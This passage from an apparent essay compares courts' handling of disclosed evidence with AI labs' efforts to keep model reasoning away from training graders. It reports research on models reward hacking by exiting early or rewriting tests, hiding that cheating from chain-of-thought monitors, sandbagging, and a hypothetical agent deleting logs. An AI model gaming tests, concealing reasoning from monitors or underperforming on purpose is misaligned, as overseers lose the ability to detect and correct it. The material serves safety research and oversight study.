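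Samples and sandboxes also depend on the company knowing, and admitting, what it has. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors accused Meta of training its Llama models on pirated books. A company witness testified that Meta had been unable to find evidence of what it had downloaded, but in April 2025 Meta produced a former employee's download logs. The authors also learned of a database showing internal approvals for acquiring such material, but only because a document they had received linked to it. The court ordered a search of that database in November 2025, five months after it had ruled for Meta on fair use. METR's investigators could check their transcripts against a second set of records, but these authors found the gap in Meta's disclosure largely by luck.

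### Disclosure in phases

A judge can also order disclosure in phases, starting with a small sample of the evidence to see whether the rest is worth producing. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case, the court had a sample of old backup tapes restored to estimate how many useful emails the others might contain. It then allowed further restoration but made the employee seeking the emails pay part of the cost.

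Dividing evidence-gathering into phases becomes a way of withholding evidence when one side defines the first phase narrowly and then argues that it produced too little evidence. Two Black homeowners sued the insurer State Farm, alleging that its software made the claims process slower and more burdensome for Black customers. The first phase covered only which tools existed. State Farm handed over about 14,700 pages and confirmed using nearly two dozen tools. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked what the tools were for or whether they could detect bias, State Farm's lawyers objected that the questions were outside the phase's scope. The company then asked the court to decide, on the evidence from the first phase, whether the case could proceed as a class action. In June 2025, the judge refused and ordered the second phase to go ahead.

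UnitedHealth tried something similar in a case about nH Predict, a program that predicts how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. It proposed to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the program had replaced doctors in decisions about the named patients. The plaintiffs, however, alleged that the company set targets to keep stays close to the program's predictions and disciplined staff who departed from them. Knowing whether a doctor had signed a form would do little to establish that. The judge rejected the proposal, noting that UnitedHealth had resisted discovery throughout the case.

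Both judges saw the problem, which is somewhat reassuring. But when the State Farm ruling came, about two and a half years after the homeowners sued, they still had no data on individual claims. A limit on disclosure that seems sensible at first can decide a case if nobody later widens it.

### Deciding how much access is enough

Cen, Ismael and Zheng propose a three-part test that judges could apply to such disputes. The judge first compares what each side has in seven areas: the model, data, documentation, logs from actual use, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The request fails if the requesting party could already prove its claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.

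The judge then weighs benefit against risk. The benefit of access is roughly what the requesting party would have to spend to get the equivalent by other means. The risk is what the company might lose, taking into account how likely the loss is. The judge works out the ratio for the access requested and for a baseline, the least access that would allow someone to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes if

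benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline / risk of baseline

Finally, the company may offer a substitute, such as a sandbox or a neutral expert. The substitute must be as useful for proving the claim and have no worse a ratio. A company unwilling to disclose anything may instead let the fact-finder draw an adverse inference.

Suppose a customer sues over the March leak, and the baseline is a chance to run the same agent on a dummy database, with a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $50,000, for a ratio of 4. Access to the agent's logs and chain of thought from the first week might have a benefit of $500,000 and a risk of $100,000. That ratio is 5, which is higher than the baseline, so the request passes. A request for the model's weights, with a benefit of $50 million and a risk of $25 million, fails because its ratio is only 2.

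The test's weakness is that it measures benefit by replacement cost. Weights are very expensive to replace, but they would add little to the customer's case once the logs were available. If the company could prove a risk of only $10 million, the request for the weights would have a ratio of 5 and pass. Cen, Ismael and Zheng chose replacement cost because nobody can know in advance how likely the evidence is to prove the claim, and they rely on the company's right to offer substitutes to catch excessive requests. That would probably work here, since the company could offer the logs. Judges would still have to settle disputes by comparing dollar figures that both sides have reason to inflate.

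In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that companies may invoke trade secrets to protect themselves from scrutiny rather than from competitors, so judges and regulators should not take such claims at face value. They propose using a system's pattern of errors to decide whether further disclosure is needed, since a company can usually reveal that pattern without exposing how the system works. Large differences in errors between social groups, or many more errors in one direction than the other, would create a presumption in favour of disclosure that the company could try to rebut. The company could then disclose in stages or give different audiences different amounts of detail.

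A rule that relies on error rates would help people who cannot justify a request without evidence, but only if someone has measured the errors. In a case about software that set care budgets for disabled people, a court ordered full disclosure, and Idaho's health department produced the training data, the formula and each participant's results. It had no records of accuracy or bias tests because it had never done any. The rule would therefore need to require companies and agencies to measure error rates, or it would reward those that avoid measuring them.

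### From the opposing party to the jury

A judge may keep evidence from the jury even after it has been disclosed in discovery. In American federal courts, three rules of evidence largely determine whether the judge excludes it or admits it with an instruction.

Rule 404(b) bars the use of a person's other wrongs as character evidence, but allows their use for other purposes, such as showing intent, knowledge or the absence of a mistake. When evidence is admissible for one purpose or against one party but not another, Rule 105 requires the judge, if a party asks in time, to restrict the evidence to its proper use and instruct the jury accordingly. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence altogether if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof.

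In the customer's lawsuit, the company would presumably want to keep evidence about the third week of March from the jury. Rule 404(b) might not help it much. The rule refers to a person's character, so the judge would have to decide whether it covers an AI agent's conduct. Even if it does, the customer could offer the deleted logs as proof of knowledge, which the rule permits. The company would then argue under Rule 403 that the deletions would make jurors too angry to judge the first week fairly.

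The word "substantially" makes Rule 403 favour admission. The official note to the rule also advises judges to consider whether a limiting instruction is likely to be effective. A judge who believes that instructions work will therefore admit more evidence, since an instruction seems to remove most of the prejudice without any drawback. This assumption about psychology influences what juries hear, though usually no one in the courtroom tests it.

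Rule-makers sometimes decide that judges have admitted too much evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 609 lets prosecutors use certain earlier convictions to attack the credibility of defendants who testify. Jurors may treat the conviction as a reason to doubt the testimony but not as evidence that the defendant committed the crime charged. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, found that many courts had been admitting convictions that were inflammatory or similar to the crime charged. In May 2026, it voted 7–2 to recommend a stricter test for convictions that do not involve dishonesty. The change would exclude more of these convictions, so courts would rely less on instructing jurors to limit how they use them.

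### When the law stops trusting the instruction

The main exception to courts' reliance on instructions concerns confessions in joint trials. The Supreme Court's most recent major ruling on this exception, *Samia v. United States* (2023), also summarizes the earlier ones.

In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), prosecutors tried George Bruton and William Evans together for armed robbery. Evans had confessed and named Bruton as his partner, but he did not testify, so Bruton's lawyer could not cross-examine him. The judge told the jury to use the confession only against Evans. The Supreme Court held that this instruction was not enough, because in some situations the risk that jurors will not or cannot obey is so great, and the consequences so serious, that "the practical and human limitations of the jury system cannot be ignored".

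Nineteen years later, *Richardson v. Marsh* limited the exception. The prosecution had edited a confession so that it did not mention Clarissa Marsh. The confession became damaging to her only when she testified that she had been in the car where, according to the confession, two men had discussed killing the victims. The court allowed the confession, citing the "almost invariable assumption of the law that jurors follow their instructions". It reasoned that a direct accusation is vivid and hard to put out of mind, but that when jurors must connect a confession with other evidence before it becomes damaging, an instruction may stop them from making the connection.

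*Gray v. Maryland* (1998) dealt with cruder editing. A detective read a confession aloud and said "deleted" wherever the defendant's name appeared. The court excluded the confession because jurors who wondered whose name was missing could simply look at the defendant sitting with his lawyer. It added that an instruction not to use the confession against him would itself show jurors whose name had been removed.

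The *Samia* case fell between these examples. Prosecutors tried Adam Samia, Carl Stillwell and Joseph Hunter together for the murder of Catherine Lee, an estate agent in the Philippines. Stillwell had told federal agents that he was driving the van when Samia shot her in it. Stillwell did not testify, but an agent described his confession to the jury, replacing Samia's name with "the other person he was with". The judge twice instructed the jurors to use the confession only against Stillwell. They convicted all three men.

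The Supreme Court upheld Samia's conviction by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, argued that the edited confession neither named Samia nor contained an obvious gap. He noted that the law already trusts jurors with harder tasks. For example, if the police obtain a defendant's own confession improperly, prosecutors may sometimes use it to attack his credibility, but jurors must not treat it as proof of guilt. Thomas reasoned that an accomplice's accusation is less convincing than a defendant's own confession, so the instruction in Samia's case should be easier to follow.

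Thomas also explained why more editing would not have worked. Stillwell faced a conspiracy charge, so the prosecution had to prove that he had worked with someone. If the confession had left out the other person entirely, the jury might have concluded that Stillwell was alone in the van with Lee and had shot her himself. The alternatives were to hold separate trials, which cost more and make victims relive events, or to give up the confession.

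Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the jurors could not have doubted that "the other person" was Samia. They knew that there were three defendants and that prosecutors accused Hunter of hiring the other two. The prosecutor had also told them at the start of the trial that Samia shot Lee from inside a van that Stillwell was driving. The confession therefore implicated Samia just as effectively as if the agent had said "deleted". Kagan concluded that prosecutors could now avoid *Bruton* by replacing a name with a phrase such as "a woman", even with only one woman on trial. Justice Jackson, who joined her, added that the majority had reversed the default rule, which in her view is that a confession the accused cannot challenge by cross-examination is inadmissible unless something cures the problem. She said that an instruction had never been enough to cure it for a confession like this one.

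Kagan's argument about the jury is more convincing than the majority's. It is difficult to imagine a juror failing to work out who the other person was, and the majority does not really claim otherwise. The majority's stronger points concern the drawbacks of the alternatives, and the observation about Stillwell shows that editing a record to protect one person can mislead the jury about another. Even Justice Barrett, who agreed with the result, thought the majority had overstated its historical evidence, which came mainly from the late nineteenth century. None of the four opinions cites an experiment on whether jurors can follow the judge's instruction.

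These rulings apply to confessions by co-defendants in criminal trials, so they would not directly govern an AI agent's logs. But their reasoning about vividness suggests which evidence jurors would struggle to disregard. If the agent wrote in its chain of thought that nobody would check, jurors who read this would find it very hard to ignore. They could much more easily ignore a table of file permissions that is damaging only when combined with two other documents. Experiments on people told to disregard evidence can test whether jurors respond this way.

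### A written warning for sentencing judges

Judges also give instructions to other judges. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge cited the scores, among other factors, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how the program calculated them.

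In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that Loomis could check the 21 facts about his criminal history that went into the program and dispute the resulting scores, and that studies in other states had found COMPAS reasonably accurate. The court did not order the company to reveal anything, but it required any presentence report containing a COMPAS score to carry a written warning that the company has kept its method secret, that the scores are based on data about groups, that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that it needs regular adjustment as populations change.

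Cen, Ismael and Zheng point out that the warning takes the place of access. A sentencing judge learns that the score may be wrong but is given no way to find out whether it is wrong about the person in court. The warning also does not indicate how much to discount the score, or whether the score is likely to be too high or too low. This makes it hard to judge whether the warning works. An instruction to disregard evidence works if the evidence has no influence on the decision, but a warning to be careful sets no such standard. A judge who ignores the warning may therefore impose exactly the same sentence as one who considers it and decides that the score is sound.

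*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on how judges treat information about a program's limits. It reports interviews with eight sitting judges in two American states who regularly used the Public Safety Assessment, a program that scores defendants before trial. The judges explained their thinking aloud as they decided whether to release fictional defendants. After each decision, they saw how the program's recommendation would have changed if one fact about the defendant had been different, and they could revise their decision. If one fewer conviction would flip a recommendation, a judge might have reason to trust it less.

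The explanations did not change the judges' decisions. At first, the judges thought the altered facts were real. Once they understood the facts were hypothetical, they set them aside, reasoning that their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Coaching did not help. Yacoby and colleagues suspect legal training was the cause, since judges learn to ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not what would have happened if the defendant had been a different person.

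The study suggests one way the *Loomis* warning could fail. The warning is about the program, not the offender, so judges who think like the eight in the study might read it, agree with it, and regard it as irrelevant to the case before them. The evidence for this is limited, because the study had only eight judges, used invented cases, and relied on a table of hypothetical scores, which is quite unlike a paragraph of plain warnings.

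### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rule-makers have considered a similar warning for jurors. Under existing Rule 702, an expert who relies on an AI system has to show that the method is reliable. The requirement is less clear when a party presents the system's output without an expert, perhaps through an employee who only ran the system. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the output itself.

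The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules released a first version of the rule for comment in August 2025. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice feared the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, while other critics expected the cost of technical experts to favour rich litigants. At its meeting in May 2026, the committee preferred a redraft that refers to artificial intelligence instead of machines in general, and that requires notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but it decided to consult specialists before publishing the new text.

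Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The specialists met the committee in Boston on 15 October. They struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), an account by the law firm Baker Botts. By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the project, Overley reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

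The redraft's explanatory note would have judges consider which records an AI system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system, and whether the opposing party has learned enough about how it works. Under such a rule, a company that wanted to rely on its system's conclusions in court would have a good reason to let outsiders test the system first. In the TrueAllele cases, by contrast, courts usually found the developer's own studies sufficient.

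The note also recommends that judges consider instructing jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The committee calls this a limiting instruction, but it does not restrict the evidence to a particular purpose. It is closer to the *Loomis* warning, and its effect would be just as hard to measure.

The committee suggested a general caution because nobody can cross-examine a machine. In *Bruton*, the Supreme Court refused to rely on an instruction because there had been no cross-examination. The situations differ, since *Bruton* concerned a criminal defendant's constitutional right to challenge a human accuser, and under Rule 707 the judge would already have found the evidence reliable. Even so, a general caution is a weak replacement for questions about how the system reached this particular result.

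Rule 707 would probably not apply to the agent's chain of thought in the March case. The rule covers output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, such as a program's opinion that two DNA samples match. The customer would offer the agent's reasoning as a record of what the agent did and why, much as another plaintiff might offer an employee's emails. The ordinary rules would therefore apply, and the judge would have to choose between excluding the reasoning and giving an instruction.

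The cases that Cen, Ismael and Zheng collected offer little guidance on that choice. Most of the fights over access took place before trial, and many of the cases were settled or dismissed, so the lawyers never reached the question of what to tell a jury about an AI system's reasoning or its conduct outside the dates in dispute. A judge facing that question would have to rely on rulings about human defendants, in which courts presume that the instruction works unless the evidence is as direct as an accomplice's accusation.

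## Keeping a model's reasoning from the graders that train it

A grader that reads a model's reasoning during training can change the reasoning the model writes later, whereas jurors who hear a confession cannot change what it says. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more common. If the reward depends on the model's chain of thought, training changes the chain of thought too.

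If an agent like the one in the March case is penalised in training for stating that nobody checks, it can avoid the next penalty by leaving the records alone or by copying them without stating this. Both earn the same reward unless the grader can recognise the copying from the agent's commands, and leaving out a sentence may well be easier to learn than leaving the records alone.

Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning from graders so that other reviewers can still rely on it. Many of these reviewers are monitors, programs that check a model's reasoning or actions for signs of misbehaviour but whose results are not used in training. Courts exclude evidence mostly to protect the verdict, whereas developers withhold reasoning from graders to keep it reliable as evidence.

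### The experiment behind the policy

The policy goes back to a March 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* describes how what was then the company's most advanced model behaved while training on programming tasks. The model was rewarded for passing a set of tests, and it found two ways to pass them without writing the program. It could exit before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the testing software skip them. Both are examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and both spread to nearly every training task.

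GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, acted as the monitor. It caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the agent's commands and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning. The difference was largest for the early exit, where the detection rate rose from 40% to 93%. Seeing the reasoning did not cause many more false alarms. With it, 77% of the alerts matched one of the two known hacks, compared with 81% without it, and some of the other alerts were probably about different hacks.

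Baker and colleagues then tested the effect of counting the monitor's verdict towards the reward. They used a less advanced model and told the agent not to edit the tests, but left it able to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the tests with the agent's edits but failed once the researchers undid them. The monitor read only the reasoning. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated more and more and wrote openly about it, so by halfway through, the monitor was catching almost every case.

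A second agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. It wrote more genuine solutions than the first agent and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical transcript, the agent considers a few strategies, mentions files it should look at, and then rewrites a test so that it passes trivially.

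Early in training, the second agent solved more tasks than the first and cheated no more often. A developer who knew when the concealment began could stop training before then. Baker and colleagues knew because they had set up the conditions for cheating. In ordinary training, a developer can't tell from a drop in alerts whether the model has stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it.

The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect. The cheating was so simple that the agent didn't need to plan it in writing, and a monitor that could also see the edited tests would have caught much of it. Elaborate misconduct may be harder to carry out without written reasoning, though Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models improve.

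They concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat less capable or more expensive model in return for reasoning they can trust. In its announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, OpenAI recommended against "applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models". Anthropic (2025) reported a similar policy in a December 2025 addition to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document describing its tests of that model. It stated that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

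### Anthropic's exposures

Four months later, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally been breaking this rule. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). In some cases the reward code included preference models, graders that predict which response people would prefer. The error affected only office tasks, tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

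Anthropic's description of the error does not explain how the company found it. In a footnote to the passage, Anthropic says it has removed some content to protect its intellectual property. Its staff can see the full text, and some outside reviewers are to see it too and be invited to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly changed the model's reasoning. Replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not lower its scores, which suggests that it wasn't hiding useful information in odd wording, but this test provides little evidence about whether the reasoning left things out. Another test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a secret side task to complete without giving itself away. On transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from about 0% for earlier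 models, a rise Anthropic calls modest but notable. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so measuring how much of the rise came from the error would require training another copy of the model without it.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other incidents. A separate error in training Opus 4.6 exposed the model's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

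Redwood Research suspects that several teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them, though it admits this is speculation. It has a stronger argument that the main error was easy to catch. If 8% of episodes were faulty, someone who read the exact input to the reward code for 100 random episodes would have had a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one fault. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood Research also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that noticing the main error would have taken a few hours, and that one person could have set up a process to prevent such errors somewhat reliably in a couple of weeks.

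Even so, Redwood Research does not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's case for its models' safety did not depend much on readable reasoning. Redwood worries more that a developer who makes this mistake repeatedly could make a similar one with an actually dangerous system.

Anthropic reported another leak in August. According to a news item carried by the broker Webull, reasoning reached the reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a reader would need to check about 3,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one leak, so automatic tests would have to do most of the checking.

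By then, more of Anthropic's argument for low risk depended on its models' reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz's commentary on the August document, explains that the argument starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Part of the evidence is that they are bad at keeping things out of their chains of thought. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false. Grading a model's reasoning can teach it to keep things out of its chain of thought, so exposing the reasoning to graders weakens the argument even if nobody can measure the effect.

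### OpenAI's exposure

When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic, it also praised OpenAI, which seemed to have kept its own models' reasoning out of grading. OpenAI later disclosed that AI graders had read the chain of thought in some of its earlier training runs, which it discovered by scanning them with a system it had built to detect this kind of training automatically. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which responds to OpenAI's account, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected.

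OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much damage. It compared the affected graders with versions that could not see the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards. A score for how well monitors could predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

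Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer writes that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news had raised about deploying the models. The remaining doubt concerns effects too small for the comparison to detect. Two graders that both lack the reasoning, but have slightly different prompts, might disagree 3% of the time, so an influence on 1% of scores could easily go unnoticed. Even an influence that small could affect a lot of data in a very large training run. If the run covered ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, an influence on 1% of scores in 1.5% of attempts would affect up to 1.5 billion tokens.

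In the review's hypothetical example, the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the grader scored, and the grader marks down only those attempts. They would make up about 15 in every million of all attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Training could teach the model to stop mentioning the wish without changing the rest of its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same. The reviewer puts the chance that the exposure suppressed something like this at about 3%. If it did, a monitor would probably still notice the model planning a harmful action, but OpenAI would have lost an early sign that something was wrong.

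OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately trained on properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. The amounts of training it tried did not change those properties, and all but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model. Redwood Research finds this evidence compelling for the properties that OpenAI tested. Rare admissions of bad intent might change at a very different rate under training.

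The review is itself based on partial information. OpenAI shared an early draft and added answers to the most important questions, but it kept the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. Its staff told the reviewer that the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasoning. The reviewer considers OpenAI's case very reasonable if readers assume that the missing details support it, but "absolutely not convincing" if they assume that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure them.

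Neither Anthropic's description of its error nor Redwood Research's two articles mention an instruction telling graders to ignore the reasoning. The errors went unnoticed, so nobody would have thought to write one. Some reward code, such as a script that only checks a number, could not have followed one anyway. The incidents therefore don't show how much the reasoning would still influence graders told to ignore it. OpenAI did measure the effect such an instruction would have had to remove. It compared scores given with and without the reasoning and could not distinguish the difference from zero.

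### Pressure from the visible answer

Keeping the reasoning from every grader does not fully protect it. Suppose that a model earns T for completing a task and loses P if its visible answer contains something undesirable. A standard form of reinforcement learning changes the model's weights in proportion to

(T − P) · ∇ log p(reasoning) + (T − P) · ∇ log p(answer | reasoning)

Each ∇ log p is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make that piece of text more likely. The penalty depends only on the answer, but it also appears in the term for the reasoning. If frank reasoning tends to come before penalized answers, training makes frank reasoning less likely too. The term for the answer can also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may start to write innocent-looking reasoning as well.

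Each problem has its own remedy. Reward targeting removes P from the first term, so the reasoning earns credit only for completing the task. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed the other remedy, which uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer. Training the answering model to look innocent then cannot change the reasoning model's weights.

Experiments with small open-weight Qwen models tested both remedies on tasks where the model had to do something it was penalised for mentioning in order to succeed. In one task, the correct answer was random, and the model could find it reliably only by reading the script that checked answers. The prompt called this script the "verifier", and the model lost reward whenever that word appeared in its visible output. The penalty never applied to the model's reasoning, but the word disappeared from there too, even though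 the model kept reading the answers from the script.

The table gives approximate averages over ten runs. Detection is how often the same check finds, in the reasoning, the content that the penalty targets in the answer.

| What the penalty targets in the answer | Penalty alone | Penalty with both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The word "verifier" | Reward 1.0, detection 0% | Reward 1.0, detection 85% |
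| Any mention of reading the script, according to an AI judge | Reward 0.45, detection 6% | Reward 0.53, detection 21% |
| A derivative written out in full, in an algebra task | High reward, detection near 0% | Reward about 1.0, detection 26% |
| Mention of a hint that gives away the answer | High reward, low detection | Reward near 0, detection about the same as with no penalty |

The remedies work well in the first three rows, although detection in the second row was only 17% even with no penalty. In the last row, they preserve the evidence but lose almost all the reward. On that task, each remedy alone reduced the reward less but also protected the reasoning less well. The models were small, the tasks were built to reveal the problem, and the models could succeed without writing down the text that vanished. The size of the effect in the largest commercial models is an open question.

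Spillover between a model's thinking and its answers during training may well have a larger effect than the accidental exposures of reasoning to graders. Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning in writing than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. Redwood's explanation is that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its thinking and its answers, so training on one affects the other. It does not think the accidents are the main cause.

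Models can also inherit the damage from earlier models. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and the earliest models in that line had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains on earlier models' outputs. A company could therefore enforce the separation perfectly from now on, and its new models could still pick up habits that older models learned before the separation.

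Training can affect a model's reasoning even when the grader does not judge its content. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded gpt-oss-120b for reaching correct answers with shorter reasoning. An AI judge rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was on a set of difficult science questions, and the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

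They then tried to repair this kind of damage by training on the reasoning itself, which a strict reading of the policy would forbid. Their method samples several chains of thought for the same prompt and gives each one the reward

(1 / length of answer) × [log p(answer | its own reasoning) − log(average p(answer | each sampled reasoning))]

The reward is high when the answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other pieces of reasoning, which means the reasoning carries information about what the model will do. A further constraint limits how much the answers that follow from a given piece of reasoning can change, to discourage the model from inventing a private code. No monitor takes part, so the model gets no feedback about what a monitor would notice.

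Anwar and colleagues tried this on a small model that they had first trained to cheat on programming tests and evade a monitor. Before the repair, the model cheated in 86.3% of its solutions, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those cases. Afterward, it cheated in 26.6% and the monitor caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 850 to about 170 in every 1,000 solutions. Most of that improvement came from the model cheating less, and the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. But the result suggests that the main danger is rewarding reasoning for satisfying a monitor, and that other kinds of training on the reasoning can help.

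### Confessions

A developer can also leave the reasoning alone and ask the model for a separate report on its conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a request to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

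Training uses two reward signals. The main answer is rewarded for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it keeps whatever it gained by cheating and earns a second reward for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

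Excluding the confession from the calculation of the answer's reward has the effect a limiting instruction is meant to have, without having to ask a grader to disregard the confession.

The grader that scores confessions can also make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the grader half the time, but admitting it is more reliable, because the grader can check a specific admission much more easily than it can search a whole program for faults. Honesty earns more reward as long as the grader accepts a true admission more often than it accepts a false denial.

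An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports this argument. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the grader often accepted the false count. The same grader scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly every failure. The task suits the method, though, because a miscount is easy to prove once someone has pointed it out.

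OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then did not confess in 4.4% of cases. Read literally, this is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken its instructions in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. Most of the missed confessions seem to have come from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake.

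In follow-up tests of a slightly improved version, training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to list the behaviour as a failure, whereas before training it had often said only that it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The test included a warning that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the missing motive is the important part for a reviewer who wants to know whether an agent acted knowingly.

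Confessions would be most valuable if chains of thought became unreadable, since they work even when the model answers without writing any reasoning. For now, they supplement chains of thought. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor confessions instead of the chain of thought, it often did worse, though in some tests it did better. A model may answer honestly about its instructions and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Confessions also report misbehaviour only after it has happened, and OpenAI has tried the method only on a small scale.

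The two reward signals may not be perfectly separate either, because the same weights produce the answer and the confession. Barak and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the model may have better access to its own earlier reasoning than an outside monitor would. But shared weights are also one of the ways a penalty on visible answers changed the Qwen models' reasoning. Heavy training to make answers look good could affect confessions in the same way, which would be worth testing before relying on them.

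### Promising a scratchpad that nobody will read

Some experimenters have tried to get frank reasoning by telling a model that nobody will read its scratchpad, a space for writing down thoughts before it answers. They then read it and often publish what they find. Critics object that these publications will end up in the training data of later models, which will learn not to believe such promises. This may already be happening, since GPT-4 said in an informal test some years ago that experimenters could see a supposedly hidden scratchpad.

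A forum post, *Should we assure AIs we won't read their scratchpad?*, argues that critics exaggerate the problem. It suggests that developers could filter reports of broken promises out of the training data, train models on invented documents that describe scratchpads as private, or rewind the model whenever it starts to reason about who is reading. The post also argues that safety testing requires deception, because testers have to convince a model that the stakes are real while they are still low. It considers a false promise about a scratchpad to be the same kind of deception.

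One commenter replied that several layers of protection would be safer, so that a model would already believe the promise before anyone altered its beliefs, and asked why researchers need to publish the results at all. The answer was that tests for scheming, such as those by Apollo Research, are valuable mainly because they alert policymakers and the public. The commenter then asked whether it is honest to alarm policymakers with tests that reveal little about future models. The reply was that even a little information can be very useful to people who had assumed that AI systems never scheme.

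The post is probably right that developers could make a model believe the promise, at least for now. But its methods protect the first lie with more deception, and they would have to work on every later model that might have read about the earlier experiments. Keeping the promise would avoid this problem but make the scratchpad useless to monitors.

A developer could make the narrower promise that monitors may read the scratchpad but no grader will ever score it. This would remove the direct reward for hiding things, though not the indirect pressure from training on answers. The promise would be true if the developer could keep it, but Anthropic set itself nearly the same rule and broke it in about 8% of the episodes that trained Mythos Preview.

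## What a partial view misses and what reviewers infer from the gap

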